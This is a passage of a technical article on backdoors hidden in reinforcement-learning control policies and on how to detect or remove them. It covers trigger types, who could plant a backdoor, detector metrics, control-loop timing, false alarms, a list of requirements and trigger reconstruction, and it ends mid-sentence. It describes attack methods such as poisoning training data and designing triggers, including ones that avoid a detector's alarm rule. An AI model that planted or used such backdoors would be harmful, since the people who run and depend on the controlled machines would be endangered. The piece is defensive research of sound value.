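# Stopping backdoor triggers in learned control policies in real time: what a defence must do and where current methods fall short

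## What is a backdoor in a learned control policy, and where can a defence act?

A backdoor in a learned control policy is a behaviour that an attacker chooses and hides in the policy. The policy switches to this behaviour when a particular signal, called the trigger, appears. Otherwise it plays its game or steers its vehicle about as well as any other policy. In *BACKDOORL*, Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) trace the idea to a 2017 attack on image classifiers. In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) were among the first to show that policies that act in an environment are vulnerable too, and researchers still tested defences published in 2026 against their attack.

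### A policy at work in Breakout

Much of the research uses the Atari game Breakout, which is simple enough to help explain the terms. The player moves a paddle left and right along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball towards a wall of bricks at the top. Each brick the ball hits disappears and earns points. If the ball drops past the paddle, the player loses a life.

A program that plays Breakout runs in a loop. It receives an observation (the most recent screen images), selects one of four actions, executes it and receives the next observation. Each pass through the loop is a time step. The policy is the function, usually a neural network, that the program uses to choose an action based on the observation. Most policies output a probability for each action, and the program either samples an action from those probabilities or takes the most likely one. After each time step, the game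 also outputs a reward, a number that here reflects the points just scored. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one game from start to finish. Many training methods give later rewards slightly less weight, so the return becomes $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at time step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a factor just below 1.

Reinforcement learning adjusts the network's weights by trial and error, over millions of time steps, to increase the return. Nobody supplies the right action for each position of the ball, which makes a defender's job much harder.

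Vyas (2025), in *Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes a backdoored Breakout policy in which the trigger sends the paddle to the right-hand corner wherever the ball is. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, measured an average return of 445 for backdoored Breakout policies when the trigger was absent and 33 when it was present.

### A formal definition

Yu and colleagues also give a definition that fits most of the published attacks. Write $x$ for an observation and $f_\delta(x)$ for the same observation with the trigger $\delta$ in it. Let $\pi^{cl}$ be a clean policy, $\pi^{tar}$ the behaviour the attacker wants, and $\pi^{bd}$ the backdoored policy. Then

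$$\pi^{bd}(\cdot \mid x) \approx \pi^{cl}(\cdot \mid x), \qquad \pi^{bd}(\cdot \mid f_\delta(x)) \approx \pi^{tar}(\cdot \mid f_\delta(x)).$$

The dot stands for all possible actions, so each expression is a list of probabilities. The backdoored policy assigns nearly the same probabilities as a clean policy on ordinary observations, and nearly the same probabilities as the target behaviour on triggered observations.

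Kiourti and colleagues instead define the attacker's aim in terms of returns. The backdoored policy must earn about as much as a clean policy when there is no trigger and as little as possible when there is one, while a clean policy must earn about the same in both cases. The last condition separates a backdoor from ordinary fragility. A patch that hid the ball, for example, would ruin any policy, so it would not count as a backdoor.

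These definitions are not quite equivalent, because two policies can earn the same return while assigning different probabilities to their actions. A user who tests a policy by its score checks only the return, which reveals little about whether the policy has a backdoor. With no trigger present, the backdoored Breakout policies of Kiourti and colleagues lasted between 621 and 741 time steps on average before losing a life, compared with 613 for the clean policy. It is less certain that the action probabilities match as closely. Yu and colleagues report that they differ even on trigger-free inputs, and base their defence on this difference.

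A trigger may also depend on more than the current observation. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), a paper on policies that help run mobile networks, writes the observation that reaches the policy as $s_t^\dagger = s_t + f(s_{0:t})$, where $s_t$ is the true state at time step $t$ and $f$ computes the disturbance from the whole history of states up to $t$. The next state depends on the true state and the action taken, so the attacker falsifies only the policy's input. A defence that recovered $s_t$ from $s_t^\dagger$ would therefore also restore the policy's normal behaviour. The formula suits an attacker who tampers with a sensor or a data feed, but it fits poorly when the attacker changes the scene itself, because the observation is then accurate and there is nothing to restore.

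### What a trigger can look like

The trigger in *TrojDRL* is a 3×3-pixel patch in the upper left corner of the screen. When the patch was present, policies that the attackers had trained towards one target action chose it 99% to 100% of the time across six Atari games. In Breakout, such a policy lost a life after an average of 24 time steps of continuous exposure, compared with 723 for a clean policy shown the same patch. The attackers had altered only 20,000 of the 80 million training observations (0.025%), so a defender searching the training data has few traces to find.

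The weakness of such a patch is that Breakout never draws a square in that corner. In *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*, Ashcraft and Karra (2021) call a trigger simple if it lies outside $\Omega$, the set of all observations that the environment can produce, and in-distribution if it lies inside $\Omega$. For Breakout, they suggest a particular combination of ball position, speed and direction as an in-distribution trigger. Their main experiment uses a small grid world in which the policy must reach a green square without stepping into lava. Each map contains a river of lava with one gap, and a separate row of three lava squares. When the row and the river happen to form a cross or a T, the backdoored policy walks into the lava. It reached the goal in 97 of 100 test episodes without the cross, and went to the cross in 94 of 100 episodes with it.

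Besides belonging to $\Omega$, a usable trigger must be extremely rare in normal operation, and the attacker must be able to bring it about on purpose, according to *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024). A pattern that turned up every few minutes would set off the backdoor in ordinary use and expose it. The paper's example in Breakout is a single tile missing from the wall.

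In a contest between two players, the attacker can trigger the backdoor without tampering with the victim's observations. Wang and colleagues used the opponent's own movements as the trigger in simulated contests where two-legged or four-legged bodies race, block or wrestle each other. When the opponent stood still for a while, the victim's chance of winning fell by between 17 and 37 percentage points across four contests, for example from 49.9% to 23.8% in a race between four-legged bodies. In the two-legged race, 69.3% of the triggered games ended in a tie, so the victim lost less often with the trigger than without it (20.8% against 52.2%). Because the victim's network carries memory from one time step to the next, it can keep failing after the opponent starts to move normally again.

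An instant trigger fits into one observation, as the pixel patch and the lava cross do, while a sequential trigger is spread over several time steps. Yu and colleagues tested a sequential trigger in which a patch appears in each corner of the screen in clockwise order, over four consecutive time steps. Because the order is part of the trigger, a detector that judges each observation separately cannot recognise the whole pattern. Outside games, *BAFFLE* (2022) describes an attack on a traffic control system in which one malicious vehicle sets off the backdoor by speeding up or slowing down, which is normal behaviour on a road.

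### Who could plant a backdoor

Training a good policy takes computing power and expertise, and Vyas and colleagues point out that many users therefore rely on policies from larger organisations. Some users pay a company to train the policy, while others download a finished one. In both cases the supplier can depart from the normal training procedure in any way. Wang and colleagues observe that the customer may notice suspicious program code but cannot find a backdoor in a network's weights. Ordinary testing does not help much either, because the policy performs well on every test that lacks the trigger, and the customer does not know what the trigger is.

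People other than the policy's supplier can also plant a backdoor. Kiourti and colleagues also considered an attacker who provides the training environment while the customer trains the policy and can monitor the process. This attacker can alter observations and rewards but not actions. The resulting Breakout policies performed almost as badly, losing a life after 26 time steps with the trigger present, compared with 24 for policies trained by an attacker with full control of training. A dishonest employee at an otherwise trustworthy company could do something similar. Vyas and colleagues give the example of someone who changes a driving policy's rewards so that the car ignores stop signs with a certain sticker nearby.

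Later work describes more kinds of attack. *BAFFLE* covers policies trained on a fixed set of recorded data, where the dataset's publisher could be the attacker. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes attacks through supplied agents or environment components that interact with the victim in legitimate ways, and others that edit the weights after training. Vyas describes an attack that flips bits in a computer's memory while it runs a previously clean policy. No inspection before deployment could find this last backdoor, because it does not exist yet.

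### Why defences for image classifiers do not carry over

In control, a policy's actions help determine what it observes next, whereas an image classifier's wrong label does not change the next picture. If a trigger causes a policy to move a paddle to the wrong side of the screen, the paddle starts the next time step in a worse place and is still there when the trigger disappears.

Harm therefore builds up over time. The ball in Breakout takes roughly 20 time steps to travel from the paddle to the wall and back, so a policy that fails after 24 triggered steps has missed one of the first balls to return. The score shows no problem during most of those steps. *PolicyCleanse* (2022), which deals with triggers in an opponent's moves, likewise notes that the reward falls noticeably only after several steps. A defender often has a short interval in which a correction can still prevent the loss,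 but that interval is over by the time the reward drops. Guo and Huang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, add that a defence in operation must judge each step without knowing the later ones, which rules out methods that need the complete episode.

The other difficulty is the lack of correct answers. Every training picture for a classifier has a true label, whereas in most positions of a game several actions are acceptable and the policy outputs only action probabilities. One existing defence deletes suspicious examples from the training data and retrains the classifier on the rest. Kiourti and colleagues found that it is unclear how to retrain a control policy this way, because there are no true labels and returning to the environment could bring in new poisoned observations.

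The experimenters also tried activation clustering, which collects the network's internal signals for all inputs that lead to the same output and sorts them into two groups, on the assumption that clean inputs form one group and triggered inputs the other. But the Breakout policy chose the same action for two different reasons even on clean inputs. Clean inputs therefore filled both groups, and the triggered ones ended up mixed into one of them, even though they made up 10% of the sample in that test. Sorting into three groups did isolate the triggered inputs, but the experimenters knew to try three only because they knew which inputs they had poisoned.

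An attacker can also train the policy to act at random when the trigger appears, in which case a defence that searches for a single suspicious output will not find one. In Breakout, such policies lost a life after 20 triggered time steps, no later than policies with one target action.

### Where a defence can act

An offline defence inspects or repairs the policy before deployment, while a runtime defence monitors the policy as it controls the system. A runtime defence can act on the observation, on the internal activations the observation produces in the network, or on the resulting action. Which of these options are available depends on how much the defender knows about the policy.

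Offline defences tend to need the most access and resources. Repairing a policy means changing its weights, so the defender needs those weights, computing power for further training and an environment to train in. According to Guo and Huang, one such defence also needs the value network, which estimates future returns during training. A user who downloads only the policy does not have this network. Other defences search for the trigger by experiment. *PolicyCleanse* looks for moves by an opponent that make the policy fail, and *Plan2Cleanse* uses Monte Carlo planning, which plays out many possible futures. These searches can't be run on a real car, so in practice they need a simulator.

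A defence that acts on the observation can treat the policy as a black box. In *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022) place a filter in front of the policy that removes whatever does not resemble normal observations. The filter needs a small number of recorded observations and no retraining. A defence that uses activations needs access to the inside of the network, so Vyas and colleagues assume that the user has both the architecture and the weights. At the output, Yu and colleagues compare the policy's action probabilities with those from normal operation, while Guo and Huang need only the observation and the action that the policy selected.

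| Where the defence acts | What the defender needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | An environment or simulator to test in; for repair, also the weights and computing power | *PolicyCleanse* |
| On the observation | Control over the policy's input; clean observations | Bharti and colleagues |
| On the activations | Architecture and weights; clean episodes | Vyas and colleagues |
| On the action | Action probabilities; clean episodes | Yu and colleagues |
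| On the action, policy as a closed box | Observations and selected actions; clean episodes | Guo and Huang |

All of the runtime methods in the table need a clean environment, where the defender can record normal behaviour and be sure that no trigger is present. *ORAN-DEFEND* records 2,048 observations by default, while Guo and Huang collect 20,000 episodes. A clean environment is plausible for a video game but harder to guarantee for a road or a telephone network, where an attacker might already be present during the recording. Triggered behaviour would then pass as normal.

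Recognising a trigger does not by itself prevent harm. Something must also alter the input, replace the action or hand control to a person. The filter of Bharti and colleagues alters every observation, harmless or not, without first trying to recognise a trigger. The other runtime methods in the table must first determine whether something is wrong, and their value depends on how often they are right.

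### How to measure a detector

Most detectors compute a score for each time step and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose three triggered time steps receive the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four harmless ones receive 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.6, the detector catches two of the three triggered steps, a recall of 67%, and flags one of the four harmless steps, a false-positive rate of 25%. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 raises the recall to 100% and the false-positive rate to 50%.

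Both numbers depend on the threshold, so researchers often report the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The example contains 3 × 4 = 12 such pairs. The triggered score of 0.9 is higher than all four harmless scores, 0.7 is higher than three, and 0.4 is higher than two, so the AUROC is 9/12, or 0.75. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

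A detector with a good AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Against one recent attack on Breakout, Guo and Huang report an AUROC of 0.864, a recall of 79.6% and a false-positive rate of 9.7%. If 10 of 1,000 time steps contain the trigger, a detector with those rates catches about 8 of them and raises about 96 false alarms on the 990 harmless steps, so only about one alarm in thirteen is real. This proportion falls as the trigger becomes rarer, even though recall, false-positive rate and AUROC stay the same.

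It also matters whether false positives are counted per episode or per time step. The detector of Vyas and colleagues classifies whole episodes. It caught 92% of those with a lava-cross trigger at a false-positive rate of 3%, which is about one false alarm in 33 harmless episodes. A rate of 9.7% per time step means about 19 false alarms in every harmless episode of 200 steps.

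## How fast, accurate and adaptable must a runtime defence be?

When Vyas and colleagues ran Bharti and colleagues' filter on Breakout, it took several days, longer than training the policy. They concluded that backdoors in changing environments call for "immediate, effective, and ideally real-time countermeasures", but did not say how fast a countermeasure must be. The required speed depends on how often the controlled system needs an action and how many wrong actions it can survive. These are separate limits, and a defence can meet one but not the other.

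### Fitting into the control period

The control period is the time available for one time step. Within it, the system must read its sensors, run the policy, run the monitor (the part of the defence that looks for signs of a backdoor) and, after an alarm, replace the policy's action with another. For a control period $T$, this means

$$t_{\text{sense}} + t_{\text{policy}} + t_{\text{monitor}} + t_{\text{intervene}} \le T.$$

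The whole chain must finish within the control period even on the slowest time step, because the robot keeps moving during the computation. This condition follows from how a control loop works, not from any of the backdoor papers. Suppose that the chain takes 5 ms on 99 steps out of 100 and 30 ms on the other. The average is 5.25 ms, well below a control period of 20 ms, but at 50 decisions a second the system misses a deadline every two seconds on average. On those steps it must either act without a check or repeat its last command.

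Learned policies on robots often make 50 decisions a second. *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) and *Booster Gym* (2025) report this rate for humanoid robots, and *Tune to Learn* (2026) reports it for a robot arm. On the arm, a simpler controller converts the policy's target positions into motor torques 1,000 times a second. It also limits the torques and how quickly they can change, which can soften a single bad command, but it will still carry out a series of harmful commands if each one stays within the limits.

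Decision rates vary more widely among racing drones. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes drones that decide 50 times a second. The drone in *SkyDreamer* (2025) decides 90 times a second, a rate set by its camera. The drone in *MonoRace* (2026), which beat three human world champions, decides 500 times a second. Its network has only three layers of 64 neurons and runs on the flight controller's small processor, so a monitor several times larger than the policy might not fit.

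The shortest control periods come from nuclear fusion. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues ran a learned policy that sent a new command every 250 microseconds on a tokamak in the United States (*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, 2025). Xing, Ma and colleagues designed their policy in a simulation with a control step every 100 microseconds before they tried it on the real machine (*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, 2026).

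Radio networks allow far more time. According to *Plan2Cleanse*, the near-real-time control loop in O-RAN, an open design for mobile networks, takes between 10 ms and 1 s. The paper's average of 26.1 ms per mitigation would fit a 100 ms loop but not a 10 ms one.

| System | Decisions per second | Control period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio network | 1 to 100 | 10 ms to 1 s | *Plan2Cleanse* |
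| Humanoid robot | 50 | 20 ms | *Booster Gym* |
| Robot arm | 50 | 20 ms | *Tune to Learn* |
| Racing drone with a camera | 90 | 11 ms | *SkyDreamer* |
| Racing drone with direct motor control | 500 | 2 ms | *MonoRace* |
| Plasma shape | 4,000 | 0.25 ms | Subbotin and colleagues |
| Plasma height, in simulation | 10,000 | 0.1 ms | Xing and colleagues |

A runtime monitor can use only the time that the rest of the control chain leaves free in each step. In *Mind the Phase* (2026), a policy for the four-legged robot Spot computed a new action about every 18 ms, with an end-to-end latency of 2 to 5 ms, which leaves roughly 13 ms for a defence. The experimenters also logged when the sensor data arrived, the waiting time and the network's computing time at every control step. A defender needs the same kind of log, with the monitor included, to check that even the slowest step finishes in time.

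However, using up the spare time can make control worse. An action sent 13 ms later is based on sensor readings that are 13 ms older, and a policy trained on fresher readings may balance or steer less well. *SkyDreamer* handles occasional slow steps with a buffer. The computer sends each motor command with a time at which the drone should execute it, which evens out the timing, but the buffer can only absorb delays up to its own length.

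A defender could also let the robot execute each action while the monitor is still checking it. The monitor can then use the whole control period, but the alarm comes one step late. Whether this delay is acceptable depends on the second time limit.

Published run times rarely show whether a defence is fast enough for real-time use. Yu and colleagues report that 1,000 episodes took 16.22 minutes with their defence and 13.75 minutes without it, an increase of 18%. This overhead is small, but it is an average measured on a powerful desktop graphics card (an RTX 5090). It does not show how long the slowest step took, or how long any step would take on a robot's onboard processor.

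### Acting before the point of no recovery

A monitor that finishes every step on time may still need many steps to become suspicious. Let $D$ be the detection delay, $I$ the number of further time steps before the intervention takes effect, and $N$ the largest number of harmful steps from which the system can still recover. The defence prevents the failure only if

$$D + I \le N.$$

Guo and Huang give the most useful figures for $N$ in the backdoor literature. They observed that backdoored policies typically needed at least 7 consecutive malicious steps to fail in Atari games and at least 10 in two-player contests in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They therefore tested their detector only on the first four steps after the trigger. An alarm within those steps would typically come at least three steps before failure in Atari and six in MuJoCo.

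These figures are best read as upper limits on the time a defence has, because recovery becomes impossible before the failure occurs. In Breakout, for example, the life is lost once the ball is too low for the paddle to reach. The deadline also varies within a game. Kiourti and colleagues found that their backdoored Breakout policy lasted 24 triggered steps on average, so many episodes leave much more time than the fastest ones. A defence designed around the average would act too late whenever the trigger appeared at a bad moment.

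The number of steps does not carry over to other machines either, since seven steps last 140 ms at 50 decisions a second but only 14 ms at 500. For a new system, the defender could measure $N$ in a simulator by forcing harmful actions for a set number of steps, switching to the fallback action and recording whether the system recovers. Repeating this with longer exposures would show where recovery starts to fail. The result depends on both the machine and the fallback, since a better fallback can rescue the system from a worse position.

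Plasma control shows how quickly the margin can disappear. Xing and colleagues explain that without control, any vertical displacement of a stretched plasma grows exponentially. If the displacement starts at $z_0$ and grows at rate $\gamma$, it reaches a limit $z_{\max}$ after

$$t = \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{z_{\max}}{z_0}.$$

In Subbotin and colleagues' experiments, the learned policy typically kept the average error between 1 and 5 mm, and they ended training episodes when the displacement reached 50 mm. Growth from 5 mm to 50 mm takes about 3.3 doublings. A monitor that raised the alarm at 2.5 mm instead of 5 mm would gain only one more doubling, which may be a very short time, since plasma instabilities can grow within milliseconds, as they note.

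Measurement also takes up some of that time. The simulation by Xing and colleagues delays the controller's measurements of movement by 1 ms, or ten control steps, to imitate the machine's real measuring equipment. A monitor that used the same sensors would have the same delay.

Fusion researchers already allow time for the intervention when they set deadlines for predicting disruptions, which are sudden losses of the plasma that can damage the machine. *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms* (2026) uses a deadline of 40 ms before the disruption, which reflects the minimum time that the protection system of ITER, a large experimental reactor, needs to activate. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026) gives 50 to 100 ms as the warning a control system needs to end the plasma safely. Computation can take much less time. *A real-time disruption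 prediction and mitigation system for the EXL-50U spherical torus* (2026) reports an end-to-end latency below 1 ms. None of these papers deals with backdoors, but a backdoor defence must also leave time for its intervention to work. If the intervention needs 40 ms, an alarm 30 ms before the damage is too late, however fast the detector runs.

Handing control to a person takes longer still. Vyas and colleagues suggest this for cars. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors*, a Bentham's Gaze blog post about their work, suggests that the driver could take over immediately, but it gives no control period or time limit for a car. In its drone races, *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* delayed the start of the autonomous drones by 50 to 250 ms to match human reaction times. At 50 decisions a second, 250 ms is more than 12 time steps, and a car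 at 108 km/h travels 7.5 metres in that time. A driver may take longer to react, because the racing pilot was waiting for the start signal and a driver may be looking elsewhere. An automatic fallback therefore has to keep control until the person is ready.

When a single action can cause harm, such as disconnecting an emergency call or releasing a heavy load, $N$ is zero. The monitor must check that action before the system executes it, so it cannot run in parallel with execution or wait for a second suspicious step.

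### How many false alarms are too many?

A policy that makes 50 decisions a second makes 180,000 an hour. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% per time step would raise 1,800 false alarms an hour, or one every two seconds. Published detectors start from higher rates. Guo and Huang report about 10% against a recent attack, which would mean 18,000 false alarms an hour. Yu and colleagues set their single-step threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from clean operation, so about 5% of harmless steps exceed it.

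The detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.0006% to cut false alarms to one an hour. Faster systems would need even lower rates to achieve the same. In one experiment by Subbotin and colleagues, the learned policy controlled the plasma for three seconds and made 12,000 decisions. A monitor with a 1% false-positive rate would have raised about 120 false alarms in that time.

Low false-alarm rates also take a lot of data to confirm. If a detector raises no false alarms in $n$ independent harmless trials, its true rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Guo and Huang tested on 10,000 time steps, about half of them from benign policies. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on 5,000 harmless steps, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.06%, or 108 false alarms an hour at 50 decisions a second.

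A defence can reduce false alarms by raising the alarm only after several flagged steps in a row. If errors at different steps are independent and the false-positive rate is $p$, the chance that $k$ given harmless steps are all flagged is $p^k$. The table below assumes 50 decisions a second, a false-positive rate of 10% and a recall of 80%, which are close to the figures of Guo and Huang. It counts every harmless step that completes a run of $k$ flags as a false alarm. The last column uses the sixth step because some Atari policies failed after seven steps.

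| Flags required in a row | False alarms per hour | Earliest alarm after the trigger | Chance of an alarm by the sixth triggered step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,000 | Step 1 | Over 99.9% |
| 2 | 1,800 | Step 2 | 97% |
| 3 | 180 | Step 3 | 82% |
| 4 | 18 | Step 4 | 57% |
| 5 | 1.8 | Step 5 | 39% |

Requiring one more flag in a row cuts false alarms by a factor of ten, but it also delays the earliest alarm by a step and makes a miss more likely. With five flags in a row, false alarms become almost tolerable, but the defence misses the deadline in most attacks. Yu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their Atari experiments, where a short window led to premature corrections and a long one delayed the intervention and made it less effective. They settled on five consecutive flags.

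In practice the gain is likely to be smaller, because errors at neighbouring steps are not independent. Suppose the overall false-positive rate is still 10%, but after one harmless step is flagged, the next is flagged with 80% probability. The chance of five flags in a row is then $0.1 \times 0.8^4$, or about 4%, and false alarms rise from 1.8 to about 7,400 an hour.

Such runs of errors are likely. Xing and colleagues simulated sensor noise in which each value carried over 76% to 80% of the previous one, which helped the simulation match the real machine. That noise fades within a few control steps, but an unusual, harmless situation, such as a slippery floor, can last for hundreds. In Atari, Guo and Huang combine four consecutive screen images into each input, so one odd image can affect several inputs.

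Correct detections can also come in runs, which would make the last column of the table too pessimistic. In the extreme case, the detector gives the same result at all five steps. Waiting for five flags then changes neither the recall nor the false-positive rate and only delays the alarm by four time steps. A defender therefore has to measure alarms over long stretches of continuous operation, because randomly selected time steps do not show how errors cluster.

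How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what the defence does in response to each one. Replacing one paddle movement in Breakout may do no harm, while shutting down a plasma ends the experiment. A mild, reversible first response, such as slowing down, would let a defence react early and reduce the harm from false alarms.

### What it means to be adaptable

A defence must first of all cope with triggers the defender has never seen. Vyas and colleagues assume that the user does not know whether a backdoor exists, what it looks like or what it does. The defender therefore cannot use examples of the trigger to set thresholds, and success against a pixel-patch trigger is not evidence that the defence will stop a trigger made up of a sequence of moves.

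The defence must also tolerate harmless changes in operating conditions. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their defence may need recalibrating when opponents change or the policy is updated. Real systems change more than that. Subbotin and colleagues trained one policy on a reference plasma with only short 2 MW heating pulses. It later controlled a plasma under continuous 7.5 MW heating, although with larger deviations from the target. A monitor calibrated only on the training conditions might have raised the alarm throughout, even though the policy was still controlling the plasma.

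A monitor could update its record of normal behaviour as conditions change, but each update, like the first recording, needs a clean environment.

Finally, some attackers will know how the defence works. An attacker who knows that an alarm requires five consecutive flags has a reason to avoid runs of five, so a fixed rule is weaker than the table suggests. A detector's false-positive rate and its recall against attackers who do not know about it do not show how well it handles those who adapt. Guo and Huang tested their detector against adaptive attackers, whereas Yu and colleagues leave this to future work.

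### Normal performance, a safe fallback and realistic access

A defence is of little use if it ruins the policy's performance when no trigger is present, and results from one test may not carry over to another. Yu and colleagues found that Bharti and colleagues' filter cut the average return in trigger-free Breakout from 445 to 212. In *Plan2Cleanse*, the same filter lowered the score only from 22.9 to 21.5. The two papers used different policies and scales, so users should measure the loss on the policy they will run. An average can also hide a few episodes in which a false alarm came at the worst moment.

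The fallback action has to be safe in whatever state the system is in when the alarm goes off. Switching off the motors may be safe for a robot arm at rest, but a walking humanoid would collapse. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses this problem with a separate policy that controls 29 joints at 50 decisions a second as the robot falls. Such a policy could serve as a fallback, but it is also learned, so the defender would need to be sure that it has no backdoor.

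Some systems already have a conventional controller to fall back on. In the experiments of Xing and colleagues, the learned policy took over only for a set part of each plasma discharge, and the machine's usual controller handled the rest. The two controllers were about equally accurate, although the usual one drove the coils harder. On such a machine, switching to the usual controller because of a false alarm would do little harm.

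Realistic assumptions about a defender's access should cover hardware as well as information. Vyas and colleagues point out that even a user who has the policy's weights may lack the resources to retrain it or run a demanding defence. The computers also differ widely. The Spot robot in *Mind the Phase* received its commands from a desktop computer over a cable, while the policy in *Booster Gym* runs on the robot's own processor, which a monitor would have to share.

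### The requirements

The numerical limits in these tests depend on the application, and the defender should fix them before testing begins.

1. The defence finishes within the control period at every time step. Test: run it on the hardware that will control the system, log every step, including those with alarms, and count the missed deadlines. The target is zero. Basis: Vyas and colleagues call for real-time countermeasures; the worst-case condition is a deduction from how control loops work.

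2. The defence intervenes before the point of no recovery. Test: measure $N$ with the chosen fallback, then activate triggers at many different moments and report the share of attacks in which $D + I \le N$. Basis: the 7-step and 10-step figures come from Guo and Huang; the inequality is a deduction.

3. The defence stops irreversible actions before the system executes them. Test: list the actions that can cause lasting harm in one step, activate a backdoor that selects each of them, and count how many get through. Basis: deduction, since such actions leave no time for a later correction.

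4. False alarms stay below a fixed number per hour of operation. Test: run the system without triggers for at least three times the permitted interval between alarms, and accept the detector only if it raises none. If errors cluster, the test must last longer. Basis: deduction from the decision rates and error rates above.

5. The defence works against unknown triggers. Test: set all thresholds on trigger-free data, then report recall and detection delay separately for instant, sequential and in-distribution triggers. The worst result counts. Basis: Vyas and colleagues assume a defender who knows nothing about the trigger; the separate reporting is a deduction.

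6. The defence tolerates changes in operating conditions. Test: repeat the false-alarm and detection tests with new opponents, sensor noise, loads or surroundings, without recalibration. If recalibration is necessary, report how much trusted data and time it takes. Basis: Yu and colleagues name this weakness in their own method.

7. The defence holds against an attacker who knows it. Test: give a separate team the full design and thresholds, let it build new backdoors, and report the recall and delay against the most successful one. Basis: Guo and Huang test adaptive attackers; giving them the thresholds is a deduction from the cautious assumption that secrets leak.

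8. Normal performance stays intact. Test: compare returns with and without the defence in the same trigger-free situations, and report the worst episodes as well as the average. Basis: Yu and colleagues and *Plan2Cleanse* both measure average performance without triggers; the attention to the worst episodes is a deduction.

9. The fallback is safe. Test: start it from the states in which the detector raised true and false alarms, and count the failures. Basis: Vyas and colleagues and Guo and Huang both propose a fallback after detection; the test is a deduction.

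10. The defence needs only what the user really has. Test: ask someone outside the development team to install it with the delivered policy, the permitted data and the available computer, and record anything else that proves necessary. Basis: the limits on access come from Vyas and colleagues and from Guo and Huang; the installation test is a deduction.

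## Can the backdoor be removed before the policy is deployed?

The main advantage of repairing a policy before deployment is that the repair adds almost no computation afterwards. Retraining changes the network's weights but not their number, so each decision takes as long as before, and no time in the control period has to be reserved for a monitor. A policy that ignores the trigger also needs no alarm threshold or fallback action. It prevents even harm that a single action can cause, because it never selects that action.

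Removing a backdoor is difficult because the defender does not know what triggers it. Most repair methods first reconstruct the trigger, or something with the same effect, and then retrain the policy until it no longer responds to the trigger.

### An idea from image classification

The approach goes back to Neural Cleanse, a defence for image classifiers that Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019. For each possible label, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier give that label to every picture. An ordinary classifier needs a large patch to label every picture a cat, but a backdoored one needs only a small patch for the attacker's chosen label, because it has learned to give that label whenever the trigger appears. If one label needs a far smaller patch than the others, the classifier probably has a backdoor, and the patch is an estimate of the trigger.

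Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger patch for each label a classifier can output. *BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to control policies by treating each action as a label, and the method detected backdoors poorly in every game where it could be applied. It can't be used when actions are continuous, such as a robot's joint torques, because there is no list of labels to search. Retraining a policy on the wrong patch can also make the policy perform worse. In *Plan2Cleanse*, Neural Cleanse lowered a backdoored Breakout policy's score from 22.9 to 8.2 without the trigger and from 16.3 to 6.5 with it.

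### Reconstructing the trigger

Chen and colleagues look for the trigger in the value network, which estimates future returns. During the attack, the policy received a very high reward whenever it took the harmful action in the presence of the trigger. The value network learned from the same falsified rewards, so it predicts a high return when the trigger appears. The defender can therefore search for a small change $\Delta$ to the observations that raises the prediction:

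$$\max_{\Delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid s+\Delta)\, Q(s+\Delta, a)\Big] - \lambda_1 \lVert \Delta \rVert_1 - \lambda_2 R(\Delta).$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the predicted return after action $a$ in observation $s$. The term $\lVert \Delta \rVert_1$ penalises large changes, and $R(\Delta)$ penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours a solid patch over scattered specks. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the penalties. The full method also lets the patch vary with the observation, in case the trigger moves.

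A search on a clean policy may also find something, for instance a change that really does help the policy. Chen and colleagues tell the two cases apart by playing the game with and without the patch. They compute

$$\phi = \frac{\bar\eta(\pi,\Delta) - \bar\eta(\pi)}{\eta_{\max}},$$

where $\bar\eta$ is the average return and $\eta_{\max}$ is the largest possible difference in return in that environment. A policy counts as backdoored if $\phi \le -0.9$, which means that its real return collapses although the value network predicted an increase. If a Breakout score fell from 298 to 8 and $\eta_{\max}$ were 298, $\phi$ would be −0.97.

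The experimenters tested this on nine attack scenarios: four Atari games, two versions of a team combat game based on StarCraft, and three MuJoCo contests. Each scenario had five backdoored and five clean policies. They report the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct and equals 1 for a perfect detector. It was 1.0 in one version of the combat game and 0.909 in the Atari game Q*bert, where the method must have found all five backdoored policies and wrongly flagged one clean one. In the MuJoCo contest You Shall Not Pass it was 0.667, which means between three and five mistakes on ten policies. When the experimenters used patch size instead of $\phi$, with the best possible threshold, the three scores dropped to 0.347, 0.571 and 0.263, so measuring returns clearly helps. But five clean policies per scenario are too few to estimate the false positive rate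 well, since even a detector that wrongly flagged 45% of clean policies would have a 5% chance of flagging none of the five.

Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SHINE*, do without a clean environment and look for the trigger in the policy's failures. They run the policy where it will operate, with the attacker present, and record complete episodes along with their final results. An existing explanation method called EDGE then learns to predict each result $y$ from the whole episode as a weighted sum over time steps,

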